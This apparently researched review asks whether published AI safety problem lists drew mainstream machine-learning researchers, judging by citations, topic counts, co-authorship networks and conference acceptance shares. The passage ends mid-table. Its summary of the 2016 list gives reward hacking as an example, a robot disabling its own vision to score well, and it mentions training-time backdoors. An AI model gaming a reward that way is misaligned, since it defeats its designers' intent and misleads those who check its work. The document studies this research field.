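# Did published AI safety problem lists attract mainstream machine-learning researchers? The bibliometric evidence

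## What were the problem lists, and what would show that they attracted researchers?

AI safety is the branch of artificial-intelligence research that tries to identify and prevent unintended or harmful behaviour in AI systems. Since the mid-2010s, its researchers have published problem lists, which name open technical problems and invite other people to work on them. Most of the invitations went to specialists in machine learning, the methods by which a computer learns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Publication records can provide some evidence of whether those specialists accepted, because they show who wrote each paper, its subject, and the earlier papers it cited. The study of research through these records is called bibliometrics.

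The early lists went out to a sceptical audience. In an interview about the best-known list, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Conn (2016) recalled that researchers at that summer's four White House symposia on AI often stood up to insist that the talks stay with short-term issues. Conn worked for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and was hardly a neutral observer. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is also written as if its readers would react the same way.

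### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

That list, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), described five research problems concerning accidents, which it defined as cases where a designer had one task in mind but the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. Its running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at UC Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, then a new laboratory.

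- Avoiding negative side effects means getting a system to do its task without damaging things that its instructions never mentioned, such as a vase that stands in the robot's way.
- Avoiding reward hacking means stopping a system from scoring well by a trick, as when a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system well when people can check its work only now and then, so that the robot bins sweet wrappers and keeps lost phones without asking about each one.
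- Safe exploration means letting a system learn by trial and error without trying anything disastrous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift means that a system notices, and copes, when its surroundings differ from those it trained in, as a factory floor differs from an office.

Amodei and colleagues sorted these problems by where a design goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from an objective the designer specified badly. Oversight becomes a problem when the objective is right but takes too many resources to check often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift are failures of learning that can occur even when the objective is correct.

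Amodei and colleagues deliberately described accidents in the ordinary vocabulary of machine learning. They argued that the scenarios of superintelligent machines then prominent in public debate were unnecessary and could lead to speculative, imprecise discussions. They also suggested experiments for each problem. For distributional shift, one suggestion was to train a leading speech-recognition system on a standard dataset and make its confidence match its accuracy on noisy or accented recordings. A doctoral student could take up that project without holding any view about superintelligence and publish it without using the word "safety", which makes such papers hard to count.

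The posts that launched the list stated its purpose more openly than the paper did. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) acknowledged that many machine-learning researchers "have wondered just how much safety research can be done today", and expressed hope that the problems would inspire more people to work on safety, at OpenAI or elsewhere. Writing for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) said that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and that concerns needed grounding in "real machine learning research". Both posts conceded that research on many of the problems already existed.

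Some of the warmest early praise came from people close to the project. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone on the Future of Life Institute's website. Karnofsky (2016), in a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended the paper as a guide to the research that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, would be most excited to fund. Amodei and colleagues thank both in their acknowledgments, so this praise is not evidence that the list reached people unconnected to the project.

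### Earlier and later lists

"Concrete Problems" had a broader predecessor. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015, covered labour markets, liability law and autonomous weapons as well as computer science. Its technical part had four headings: verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (making sure that the specification has no unwanted consequences), security against manipulation, and human control once the system is running. Stuart Russell was a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark was a physicist at MIT. They wrote for economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as AI researchers. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting their priorities, but signing did not commit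 anyone to writing a paper.

Five years after "Concrete Problems" came a successor. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, offered what they called a revised and expanded collection, under four headings:

- Robustness covers systems that withstand rare events and deliberate attacks.
- Monitoring covers tools that detect misuse, report a model's uncertainty honestly and uncover hidden functions, such as a backdoor that an attacker planted during training.
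- Alignment covers the building of models that represent human values which are hard to specify, and pursue them safely.
- Systemic safety covers the use of machine learning against dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by the institutions in charge.

Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt were at Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini at Google and John Schulman at OpenAI. They said they kept to experimental work because they expected most readers to be "technical ML researchers". Their list overlaps heavily with the 2016 list on robustness and parts of alignment. Its new material includes abilities that emerge unplanned in very large models, and everything under systemic safety.

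By 2024 the lists had grown long. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies 18 challenges and poses more than 200 research questions. It covers only large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. Its many authors worked mostly at universities, including Cambridge, New York University, ETH Zurich and Peking University.

The most recent lists have a different readership. The stated goal of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) was conversation between AI scientists and policymakers. It came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Eight academics, including Russell, Tegmark and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, planned it and built the draft partly from earlier lists, including work by Hendrycks. Contributors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI,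 Anthropic, government institutes, and small safety groups such as Redwood Research. The document sorts technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release.

A second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, followed in July 2026. Its lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, and it has contributors from 13 countries. It adds a fourth area, societal resilience, on the grounds that preventing harm has proved insufficient. The organisers wanted to increase public and private investment in safety research.

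A list meant to shift funding should affect grant programmes first, and conference proceedings only some years later. A list from July 2026 is too recent to have left much trace in any publication database. Most of the evidence on whether lists attracted researchers therefore concerns the 2016 paper and, to a lesser degree, the 2021 one.

### Authors on both sides of the line

Established machine-learning researchers helped write the lists, so asking whether the lists attracted the mainstream separates the safety community too sharply from the field it was addressing. Amodei was the first author of Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system. Schulman had published a widely used method for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Carlini was known for attacks that break neural networks.

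Several also had long-standing ties to AI safety. Open Philanthropy records that in 2013 two of its science advisors, Amodei and Steinhardt, joined Karnofsky at a meeting with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. For later informal conversations about the future of AI, Open Philanthropy still listed them by their regular jobs, Amodei as a research scientist at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory and Steinhardt as a Stanford doctoral student.

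"Concrete Problems" has six authors, and it is hard to say how many of them were mainstream researchers. A mainstream researcher is one with no tie to a safety organisation, meaning any institute, laboratory, training programme or funder with a stated focus, at least in part, on the safety of advanced AI. Each bibliometric study draws up its own list of these organisations. Going by the employers printed on the paper, none of the six has such a tie, or one does if the study counts OpenAI. Including the funding listed in the acknowledgments adds Christiano, who had a Future of Life Institute grant. Including personal ties changes the count again, since Karnofsky described four of the six as friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy. Hendrycks is similarly hard to classify, because he thanked both the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy for fellowships.

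Researchers' listed affiliations also change. Hendrycks appears under Berkeley in 2021, under Elon Musk's company xAI in the 2025 Singapore document and under the Center for AI Safety in the 2026 edition. Tegmark appears under MIT in one edition and under the Future of Life Institute in the next. A study that classifies people by the affiliations on title pages can therefore put the same person in different categories even if their research hasn't changed.

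### What publication data record

A work's citation count is the number of later papers that include it in their references. The count shows that the citing researchers knew of the work, or at least thought it belonged in the bibliography, but not why they cited it. For example, three papers that cite the 2016 list each add one to its count, though they use it differently. Hendrycks and colleagues revised and extended it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the list's problem definitions with real-world cases to find what current frameworks leave out. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mention the list in a short history of the field.

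People who publish a problem list hope for uptake, meaning research on a listed problem by people outside their group. The 2021 paper is a poor example of uptake because Schulman and Steinhardt helped write both lists. The historical mention is not research on a listed problem. The re-examination comes closest to uptake, though it is partly a criticism.

Topic counts record how many papers on a subject appeared in a given period, whether or not they cite a list. They depend on a rule for deciding which papers belong to the subject. The simplest rule is a keyword search, but keywords are unreliable here. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, left out "distributional shift" because researchers use the term across many areas of machine learning. That phrase names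 one of the five problems of 2016. A search of titles and abstracts for "scalable oversight" would miss the 2016 paper itself, because its abstract uses "scalable supervision" instead.

Toner and Acharya avoided some of these problems by using citation clusters, which are groups of papers that an algorithm joins because they cite one another more than the rest of the literature. They began with 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of the papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13 clusters. They then read random samples of titles and abstracts and dropped any cluster where fewer than 40 percent of the papers looked relevant, which left eight clusters with 15,197 papers. The method finds papers that use different words for the same thing, but it also includes some irrelevant papers and misses relevant ones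 in other clusters. They described the result as exploratory and said the term "AI safety" has no clearly defined boundaries.

A raw topic count also rises whenever the field grows. If a conference doubles in size and its safety papers double too, the researchers there are no more interested in safety than before. The better measure is the safety share, which is the number of safety papers divided by the number of all papers accepted at the same venues in the same year.

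Authorship data include names, employers and, in some studies, the funders and colleagues listed in the acknowledgments. One can use the names to build a co-authorship network, a graph that links any two researchers who have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller prefer these networks to citations, which they consider a noisy and imperfect signal of how readers received an idea. Writing a paper with someone takes more commitment than citing them.

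Their design would cause problems in a study of recruitment, though. They compared AI safety with AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned with fairness and present-day harms, and labelled authors by the keywords in their safety and ethics papers alone. A computer-vision researcher with thirty ordinary papers and one on safety would therefore count as a pure safety author. For the network analysis, they then dropped everyone with only one paper in the corpus, the set of papers under study, which left 4,564 of 20,690 authors. That is sensible for studying lasting collaboration, but a study of recruitment needs to include mainstream researchers who tried a safety problem once.

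### Four claims of rising strength

"The lists attracted researchers" can mean at least four things, each of which requires more evidence than the one before. The later sections cover them in this order.

1. *Researchers noticed the list.* Citation counts bear on this directly. A high count makes the claim safe, while a low one would leave it open, because people can read a list, or hear a talk about it, and never cite it.
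2. *Papers on its problems increased.* This calls for topic counts over several years, preferably as a share of all papers. The answer can differ from one problem to the next, so a total for "safety" may hide a listed problem that hardly anyone touched.
3. *People outside the safety organisations wrote them.* Authorship data bear on this. Growth alone cannot settle it, since the safety organisations were free to hire more staff and publish more themselves.
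4. *Those people would not have written the papers without the list.* None of the three kinds of data records this, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise.

Showing that a list caused researchers to take up a problem requires a comparison. One could check whether work on the problem sped up after the list appeared or was already speeding up, or compare the listed problems with similar ones that no list mentioned. One could also ask researchers why they chose their topics. Each approach is complicated by the fact that some listed problems had an active literature before 2016, and that researchers had other inducements in those years. Open Philanthropy endorsed the list and hinted at funding within days of its publication. A researcher who took up reward hacking the following spring might have been responding to the paper or to the prospect of a grant, and the two cases can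 look the same in a publication database.

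## How often are the lists cited, and what do the citations mean?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al.) has between roughly 3,700 and 5,000 citations on Google Scholar, according to two informal sources. A review of the paper on a personal blog gave the total as 3,661 in about August 2025. By the end of April 2026, a commenter on *What holds AI safety together*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, put it at roughly 5,000.

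The two counts are hard to reconcile. By August 2025 the paper had been out for about 110 months and had averaged 33 citations a month. Going from 3,661 to 5,000 by the following April would take about 167 a month, five times as many. The rate has probably risen, because far more people publish on AI now than in 2016. But if it had climbed steadily from zero, it would have reached about 67 a month by August 2025, and the total the next April would have been about 4,200. Either researchers began citing the paper much more often, or the commenter rounded up by a lot. A year-by-year count could settle it, but neither source gives one.

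The two figures don't corroborate each other either, since both come from Google Scholar. Other databases have different rules for counting citations, which can change the total greatly. Rankless' *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile built on data from the open database OpenAlex, lists 15,200 total citations for the 2021 list's first author but only 637 "indexed" ones. An indexed citation must come from another indexed paper that has itself been cited, and the smaller figure covers 12 of his 108 papers. Neither number shows how often the 2021 list in particular is cited, because Hendrycks is also known for heavily cited work on robustness.

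There seem to be no published, dated citation totals for the later lists. The preprint page of Hendrycks and colleagues links to Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, which keep running counts, but these are of little use as evidence until someone records them with a date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is only a few months old, so even a dated total would mean little.

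Five thousand citations is a lot for one paper, but few compared with the size of the field. Roytburg and Miller counted 102,329 papers in the proceedings of twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety from 2020 to 2025. Even if all 5,000 citing papers had appeared there, they would make up less than 5 percent of that total. The actual share must be lower, since some of the citing papers date from before 2020 or appeared elsewhere. The citation total therefore supports the claim that many researchers noticed the list, but it doesn't show that most of the field did.

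### What a citation can record

Some researchers may cite the list for a method, such as the speech-recognition experiment that Amodei and colleagues proposed, and some as the source of the problem they chose to work on. Others may cite it only to support an opening remark that AI systems should be safe, for example in a paper on faster image recognition, and those citations are not evidence that they worked on the list's problems.

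A passing mention can also include a large claim about influence. In their short history of the field, Roytburg and Miller write that alignment, control and interpretability research all emerged from the 2016 agenda. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, was not among the agenda's five problems. Roytburg and Miller's paper measures who collaborates with whom and doesn't test where any of those subjects came from, so the claim is a background remark rather than a finding.

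Bibliometricians have known for decades that citations carry mixed meanings. In *Bibliography for Citing Theory, Behavior and Context*, an exchange from a specialist mailing list, a reader complained that colleagues were debating whether a citation can be negative as though nobody had written about it. The reader told them to start with Blaise Cronin's 1984 book on the citation process and a 1998 review of citation theories.

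Scite, a commercial service, uses software to label citations by whether the citing paper supports or contradicts the cited one. Its co-founder Josh Nicholson has said that, by the company's own estimate, about eight in ten of those labels are correct. The labels would help little here, because a list of open problems makes few claims that a later experiment could confirm or refute. A paper that solves reward hacking and a paper that mentions it in its first paragraph might both be labeled neutral.

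A public database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, includes citation counts for nearly every entry, but its creators warned readers not to rely on them. They wrote that citations measure, at best, how much discussion a paper gets, which is a poor guide to its importance. They also warned that the top of any ranking depends heavily on the rule for what counts as safety research, because borderline papers, such as work connected to self-driving cars or the interpretability of neural networks, have wider audiences and can crowd out everything else. They advised readers to start at the top and skip papers that weren't sufficiently devoted to the subject.

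A single inclusion decision can change the database's citation rankings. In a comment on the database's announcement, a reader pointed out that it included a 2019 paper by Hendrycks on a training method called AugMix, but not another from the same year on how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures. The missing paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 ranking by a wide margin. The commenter thought the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind, which the compilers counted as a safety organisation. One of the compilers added the missing paper but expected a later review to remove it, reasoning that someone would probably have written it even without concern about transformative AI.

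The same compiler explained that a high citation count couldn't justify including a borderline paper without evidence that safety papers in particular were citing it. For a problem list aimed at mainstream researchers, we need to know whether papers from outside the safety community cite it. Citations from people already in that community are the least informative about recruitment, and a raw total doesn't separate them from the rest.

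### An illustrative calculation

Nobody has measured how many of the citing papers work on a listed problem, so the following calculation is only an illustration, and two of its three inputs involve guesses.

The only measured proportion comes from a much broader collection, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*. Its compiler, a former quantitative trader new to the field, started with about 350 safety papers and gathered the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, confidently classified about 3,000 of those, or about 37.5 percent, as AI safety research.

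The proportion is probably lower for papers that cite "Concrete Problems", because citing a single famous paper may be only a courtesy, whereas citing three safety papers suggests a sustained interest in the subject. The low column below therefore uses 20 percent. The final step estimates how many of the safety papers work on one of the five problems, and it is based only on assumption. Plenty of safety research concerns other things, such as policy, interpretability or the misuse of chatbots.

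| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Citing papers on Google Scholar | 3,661 | 5,000 |
| Share that is about AI safety | 20% (assumed) | 37.5% |
| Safety papers remaining | 732 | 1,875 |
| Share of those that works on a listed problem | 25% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) |
| Papers remaining | about 180 | about 940 |

The high result is five times the low one, and most of the gap comes from the two percentages. An exact citation count would barely narrow the gap, since the informal Google Scholar readings differ by a factor of less than 1.4.

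Even 940 could be too low, because the safety filter removes any paper that a classifier doesn't recognise as safety research, and mainstream researchers are likely to write such papers. A roboticist who cites the list and then studies safe exploration in the ordinary language of control engineering has worked on a problem the list proposed. In the high column, the filter removes 3,125 papers. If a tenth of them were like the roboticist's, the total would rise by about 310, to 1,250.

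Other adjustments would lower it. The calculation counts papers by the list's own authors and by safety organisations, which the definition of uptake or the idea of a mainstream researcher would exclude. It also gives weak and strong papers equal weight. The compiler of the Claude-read collection thought that many of its papers, probably most, were not substantive, and blamed an academic system that rewards novelty and citations over reducing the danger from AI.

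### Work that the count misses

Citations can also understate a list's reach. The clearest candidate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second rates highly. RLHF bears directly on scalable oversight, because the learned predictor stands in for a human who can't check everything.

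The early work came partly from the people who wrote the list. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which trained simulated robots to move in complex ways from about an hour of human judgements. Both also co-wrote the later paper that applied the method to the language model GPT-2. Neither paper therefore counts as uptake, however much it advanced work on the problem.

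Many others then adopted the technique. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset that its compiler posted on LessWrong in 2026, traces a line from "Concrete Problems" through the 2017 paper to RLHF. Its keyword searches found 25 preprints on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The compiler attributes this growth to RLHF's shift from a safety topic to standard practice. Papers seldom cite the origins of a standard practice, and they are even less likely to cite a list that named the problem before the technique existed. So some of the work furthest downstream from the list may never cite it.

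Crediting the list with all 1,777 would be a mistake, though. An engineer who uses RLHF to make a chatbot more pleasant may have no interest in whether humans can supervise systems that outperform them. The compiler's line of descent also shows the order in which papers appeared and some overlap in authors, but not that one paper led to another.

Some citations are also missed because of how researchers publish. Chris Olah, another of the list's authors, is one of several researchers who publish interpretability work as interactive web articles. In the discussion of the Claude-read collection, a former member of the team remarked that the preprint copies of some articles had about zero citations. Readers presumably cite the web versions instead, so a search that starts from preprints will make well-known work look ignored.

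Some people drawn to the field by the lists do not appear in citation data. The blogger who reported the 3,661 citations first encountered the 2016 paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", through a video by Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, and says it prompted an interest in technical alignment research. The five problems appealed because they looked like projects a beginner could start on. This is one person's recollection, and the blogger was still hoping to contribute to the field someday, but it describes the kind of effect the paper was meant to have.

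The citation total and the growth of safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic don't establish the "significant impact on shaping future academic inquiry" that the same blogger infers from them. Such inferences are common, but OpenAI already existed when the list appeared, and two of the list's authors later did their best-known follow-up work there. The list could have led to the growth of safety research at such companies, or the same people's interests could have led to both.

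### A hand-picked canon of 200 papers

The commenter who gave the figure of 5,000 was making a point about the sample size of *What holds AI safety together*, which analyses 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, including "Concrete Problems". The commenter suggested citation analysis as a natural complement, since the papers citing "Concrete Problems" would far outnumber those 200 even after heavy filtering for relevance. The illustrative calculation is consistent with this, as its two estimates of the number of citing papers about safety, 732 and 1,875, are both well above 200.

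Social-science doctoral students with Columbia University addresses did the analysis to learn how people in the field collaborate. They chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark works. They followed discussions on X, LessWrong and its sister site for technical work, the Alignment Forum, and searched Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They then checked their selection against four reading lists: LessWrong's best posts on AI safety, the materials recommended by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Boaz Barak's syllabus at Harvard, and the references in a textbook by Hendrycks. The selected papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

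They built two networks from these papers. In the network of individuals, a paper with *n* authors creates a link of strength 1/√(*n* − 1) between each pair. The link is 1 for a two-person paper and one third for any two members of a ten-person team, which keeps papers with very long author lists from dominating the network. In the network of institutions, the strength of a link is ln(1 + *ab*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of authors from each institution. A ten-author paper split five and five creates a link of about 3.3, and one split nine and one creates a link of 2.3.

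More than 95 percent of the authors belonged to a single connected network. People who gave different affiliations on different papers made up less than a tenth of all authors but more than 60 percent of the top quarter by betweenness centrality, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them had moved between sectors in mid-career. The institutions with the most papers were Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, but elite universities had the best-connected partners. The students concluded that the big laboratories are surprisingly insular and that AI safety looks less like a unified field than a trading zone.

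The central place of universities doesn't show that academia took up the problem lists, because of how the papers were selected. The students set out to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, so the safety community had to recognize a paper before it could be included. A computer scientist who wrote one modest paper on side effects in 2018 and then returned to other work would be an example of uptake, but would almost certainly be missing. The selection is also somewhat circular, because one of the four reading lists comes from the 2021 problem list's lead author.

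Another commenter noted that much safety research comes out of nonprofit fellowships such as MATS, which borrow mentors from other institutions, and said this might explain why universities look so central. The students agreed that fellows might also list their graduate programmes as their affiliation. The commenter estimated that adding papers from these fellowships would bring the corpus to 400 or 500 papers, and the students said they planned to test a larger, less selective corpus.

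The 200 papers can show how people who wrote recognised safety research are connected to one another, but not what share of machine-learning researchers took an interest in the listed problems or whether that share grew. The students make no claim about that share, and they asked readers to tell them which papers were missing.

They considered using citations but decided against it. They found no convincing way to adjust a paper's citations for its age in a field that moves quickly and publishes much of its work as posts and preprints. They also found citations much more ambiguous than shared bylines.

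### How one could study the citing papers

No published study appears to have sorted the papers that cite any of these lists by who wrote them or why they cite it. Quantitative work on the field is fairly new. *AI safety* (2020) observed that surveys of safety research existed but quantitative analysis was lacking. Later studies have used citations for other purposes. Toner and Acharya, for instance, used citation links to group papers by subject, which works whether a paper engages deeply with the work it cites or cites it only as a courtesy.

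The missing study would not be very difficult. A researcher would download the citing papers from at least two databases on the same day, merge duplicates, and draw a random sample spread across years. Two people would read each paper's abstract and the sentences around the citation, then independently decide whether the paper works on one of the listed problems, borrows a definition or experiment, criticises the list, or mentions it in passing. How often they agreed would show whether the categories made sense.

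A sample of 400 citing papers would be enough for a useful answer. If 80 of them worked on a listed problem, the share would be 20 percent, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Among 5,000 citing papers, that would be between 800 and 1,200, a far narrower range than the illustrative calculation gives. A language model could classify the full set if someone first checked its decisions against the human ones. Roytburg and Miller have already used one similarly, to decide which of the conference papers matching their keywords really concerned safety or ethics.

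Sorting the authors would take more care. Affiliations and acknowledgments would identify many of those with ties to safety organisations. For the rest, the best evidence would be their publications before they first cited the list. If a researcher had written ten papers on robot navigation without mentioning safety, and then cited "Concrete Problems" in an eleventh that proposed a method for avoiding side effects, they would be a plausible recruit. Someone who had been writing about side effects since 2014 would not, because they were already working on the problem.

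A second sample should come from papers that work on the same problems without citing the list. If there are few such papers, the citing papers are a fair guide to the literature on those problems. If there are many, as the growth of RLHF suggests for at least one problem, reading the citing papers, however carefully, would cover only part of that literature, and the researcher would have to count papers by topic instead.

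## How many safety papers do the major machine-learning conferences accept?

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences rather than in journals. The three leading conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and all three reject most submissions. In 2019, about one in 300 of the papers they accepted concerned AI safety. In 2026, the share at ICLR and ICML was about one in 12.

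Those figures come from a count posted online in 2026 without peer review. A second count, covering ten conferences with more checks, gives nearly the same curve.

### The count at three conferences

The compilers of the first count wanted an overview that would help people decide which safety research to prioritise. They collected all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. They then had DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, read each title and abstract and assign the paper to one of four classes:

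- AI safety, with a focus on the most capable systems and on misalignment, where a system pursues goals that its designers did not intend
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as safety papers. It also gave each of them one of 17 subject labels and used a seven-point rubric to score how central safety was to the paper.

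| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold from 2019 to 2026, partly because the conferences grew. They accepted 4.4 times as many papers in 2026, even without NeurIPS. Safety's share of accepted papers grew 25-fold. If it had stayed at its 2019 level, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999.

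Leaving out NeurIPS affects the 2026 count of safety papers much more than their share of accepted papers, because the compilers found similar shares at all three conferences. NeurIPS accepted about 5,300 papers in 2025. If it accepts as many in 2026 and 8.3 percent of them are about safety, it will add roughly 440 safety papers and bring the year's total to about 1,440.

The 25-fold figure is sensitive to small counting errors because it starts from only nine papers in 2019. If the model missed five safety papers from that year, the starting share would be 0.5 percent and the growth 16-fold. The rise of 8 percentage points, from 0.3 to 8.3 percent, would hardly change, so it is the safer number to quote.

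The compilers published their prompts, their code and the model's reasoning for each safety paper, so anyone can dispute a particular decision. They say they revised the prompt to make the classifications fair by their own criteria, and they call the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes inherently fuzzy. But they report no accuracy figure, such as how often the model agreed with a human reader on a random sample of papers.

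Accepted papers are also an incomplete record of researchers' interest. The compilers point out that much safety work appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. The safety share of accepted papers could also rise either because researchers submitted more safety papers or because reviewers became more willing to accept them. The conferences' overall acceptance rates stayed between 20 and 30 percent, but that doesn't show what proportion of safety submissions were accepted.

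### The count at ten conferences

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, counted safety papers for a very different purpose, to test its argument that AI safety neglects racism against Black people.

Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The ten were the three major machine-learning conferences, three on language processing, three on ethics and society, and AAAI, which covers AI broadly. Silva and Oduro left out workshops and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks.

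They defined safety narrowly, as research on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Work on making a language model robust to attack counts as safety, but similar work on an ordinary image classifier counts as reliability, a separate category. Interpretability research counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if it studies a toy model.

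The definition follows AI companies' safety frameworks and two research agendas, including the 2025 Singapore Consensus, so a problem list helped determine which papers counted as safety research. The definition fits the 2016 list less well. Distributional shift is one of that list's five problems, but a paper on how well an image classifier handles it would normally be excluded from the count.

The classification had two stages. In the first, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used each paper's title and abstract to label it as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro told the model to choose safety or ethics in doubtful cases, because the second stage could remove papers kept by mistake but couldn't recover any that had been dropped. The first stage kept 3,172 papers as possible safety research and 5,202 as possible ethics research.

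In the second stage, a closely related DeepSeek model reread those papers using a prompt of about 4,100 words that included worked examples of difficult cases. It scored each paper 1 if safety (or ethics) was a side note, 2 if it was one of two equal goals, and 3 if it was the main goal. For example, an abstract about faster training that mentions safety only in its last sentence should score 1. Dropping the papers that scored 1 left 2,182 confirmed safety papers, 69 percent of those the screen had kept.

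The number of confirmed safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). Only 63 of the 2,182 confirmed papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, so almost all the growth was at conferences where ordinary machine-learning and language researchers publish.

The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same years, mostly in line with the growth of the conferences, and their share stayed between 5 and 7 percent. If the models were just more likely to classify recent abstracts as concerned with harm, the ethics share should have risen as well.

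### How far to trust the labels

Silva and Oduro checked their labels by running both stages again on samples of papers with Gemma 4, a model from a different family, using the same prompts. They reported how often the two models agreed, and also Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the rate expected if each model assigned labels at random in the proportions it actually used. Kappa is 0 when the models agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

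Silva and Oduro weighted the first-stage sample of 400 papers, 100 from each class, to match the whole corpus. The models agreed on whether to keep or drop a paper 98 percent of the time. Most papers have nothing to do with safety or ethics, so two models dropping papers at random, at the same rates as these models, would agree about 78 percent of the time. The kappa of 0.89 is very good and means that the models closed 89 percent of the gap between chance and perfect agreement.

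The models did worse at the second stage, which judged whether safety or ethics was a real motive of the paper. They agreed 85 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.46, or moderate on the usual scale. Because more than three-quarters of the screened papers pass this test, chance alone would produce about 72 percent agreement, and the models closed less than half of the gap between that and perfect agreement. Silva and Oduro call this their weakest label. They also report a value of 0.79 for Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that is more stable when one label is much more common than the other.

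The DeepSeek model confirmed 77 percent of the screened papers. Agreement of 85 percent with a kappa of only 0.46 implies that Gemma confirmed about 91 percent, so a count based on Gemma's labels would probably be higher. One of the two human authors read the 34 sampled papers on which the models disagreed and sided with DeepSeek on 29 of them, which favours DeepSeek's stricter count.

The same author reviewed 30 disagreements from the first stage and sided with Gemma on 18. In all 18, DeepSeek had kept a paper that the author would have dropped, as expected, since the screening instructions were to keep doubtful cases.

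The author read only the papers on which the models disagreed, so these checks would have missed any mistake that both models made. The kappa of 0.46 covers safety and ethics papers together, and there is no separate figure for safety alone. It comes from a sample of 454 papers, of which 254 were included because they dealt with race and only 100 were picked at random from the other safety papers.

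Most of the headline 13-fold growth in the safety share depends on the weak second stage, which produces the least reliable label in the study. The share of papers that passed only the first stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the confirmed share in every year. Silva and Oduro take this steady gap as evidence that the lenient screen did not create the trend. That holds for the rise in percentage points, but not for the 13-fold growth. Adding 1.5 to 2 points to each end gives a rise from between 2 and 2.5 percent to about 8 percent, or three- to fourfold.

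### Side by side, 2020 to 2025

The table below combines 2021 and 2022, because subtracting the other years from the ten-conference total leaves 126 papers for those two years together.

| Year | Safety papers, three conferences | Share | Safety papers, ten conferences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 | 0.7% | 34 of 6,946 | 0.5% |
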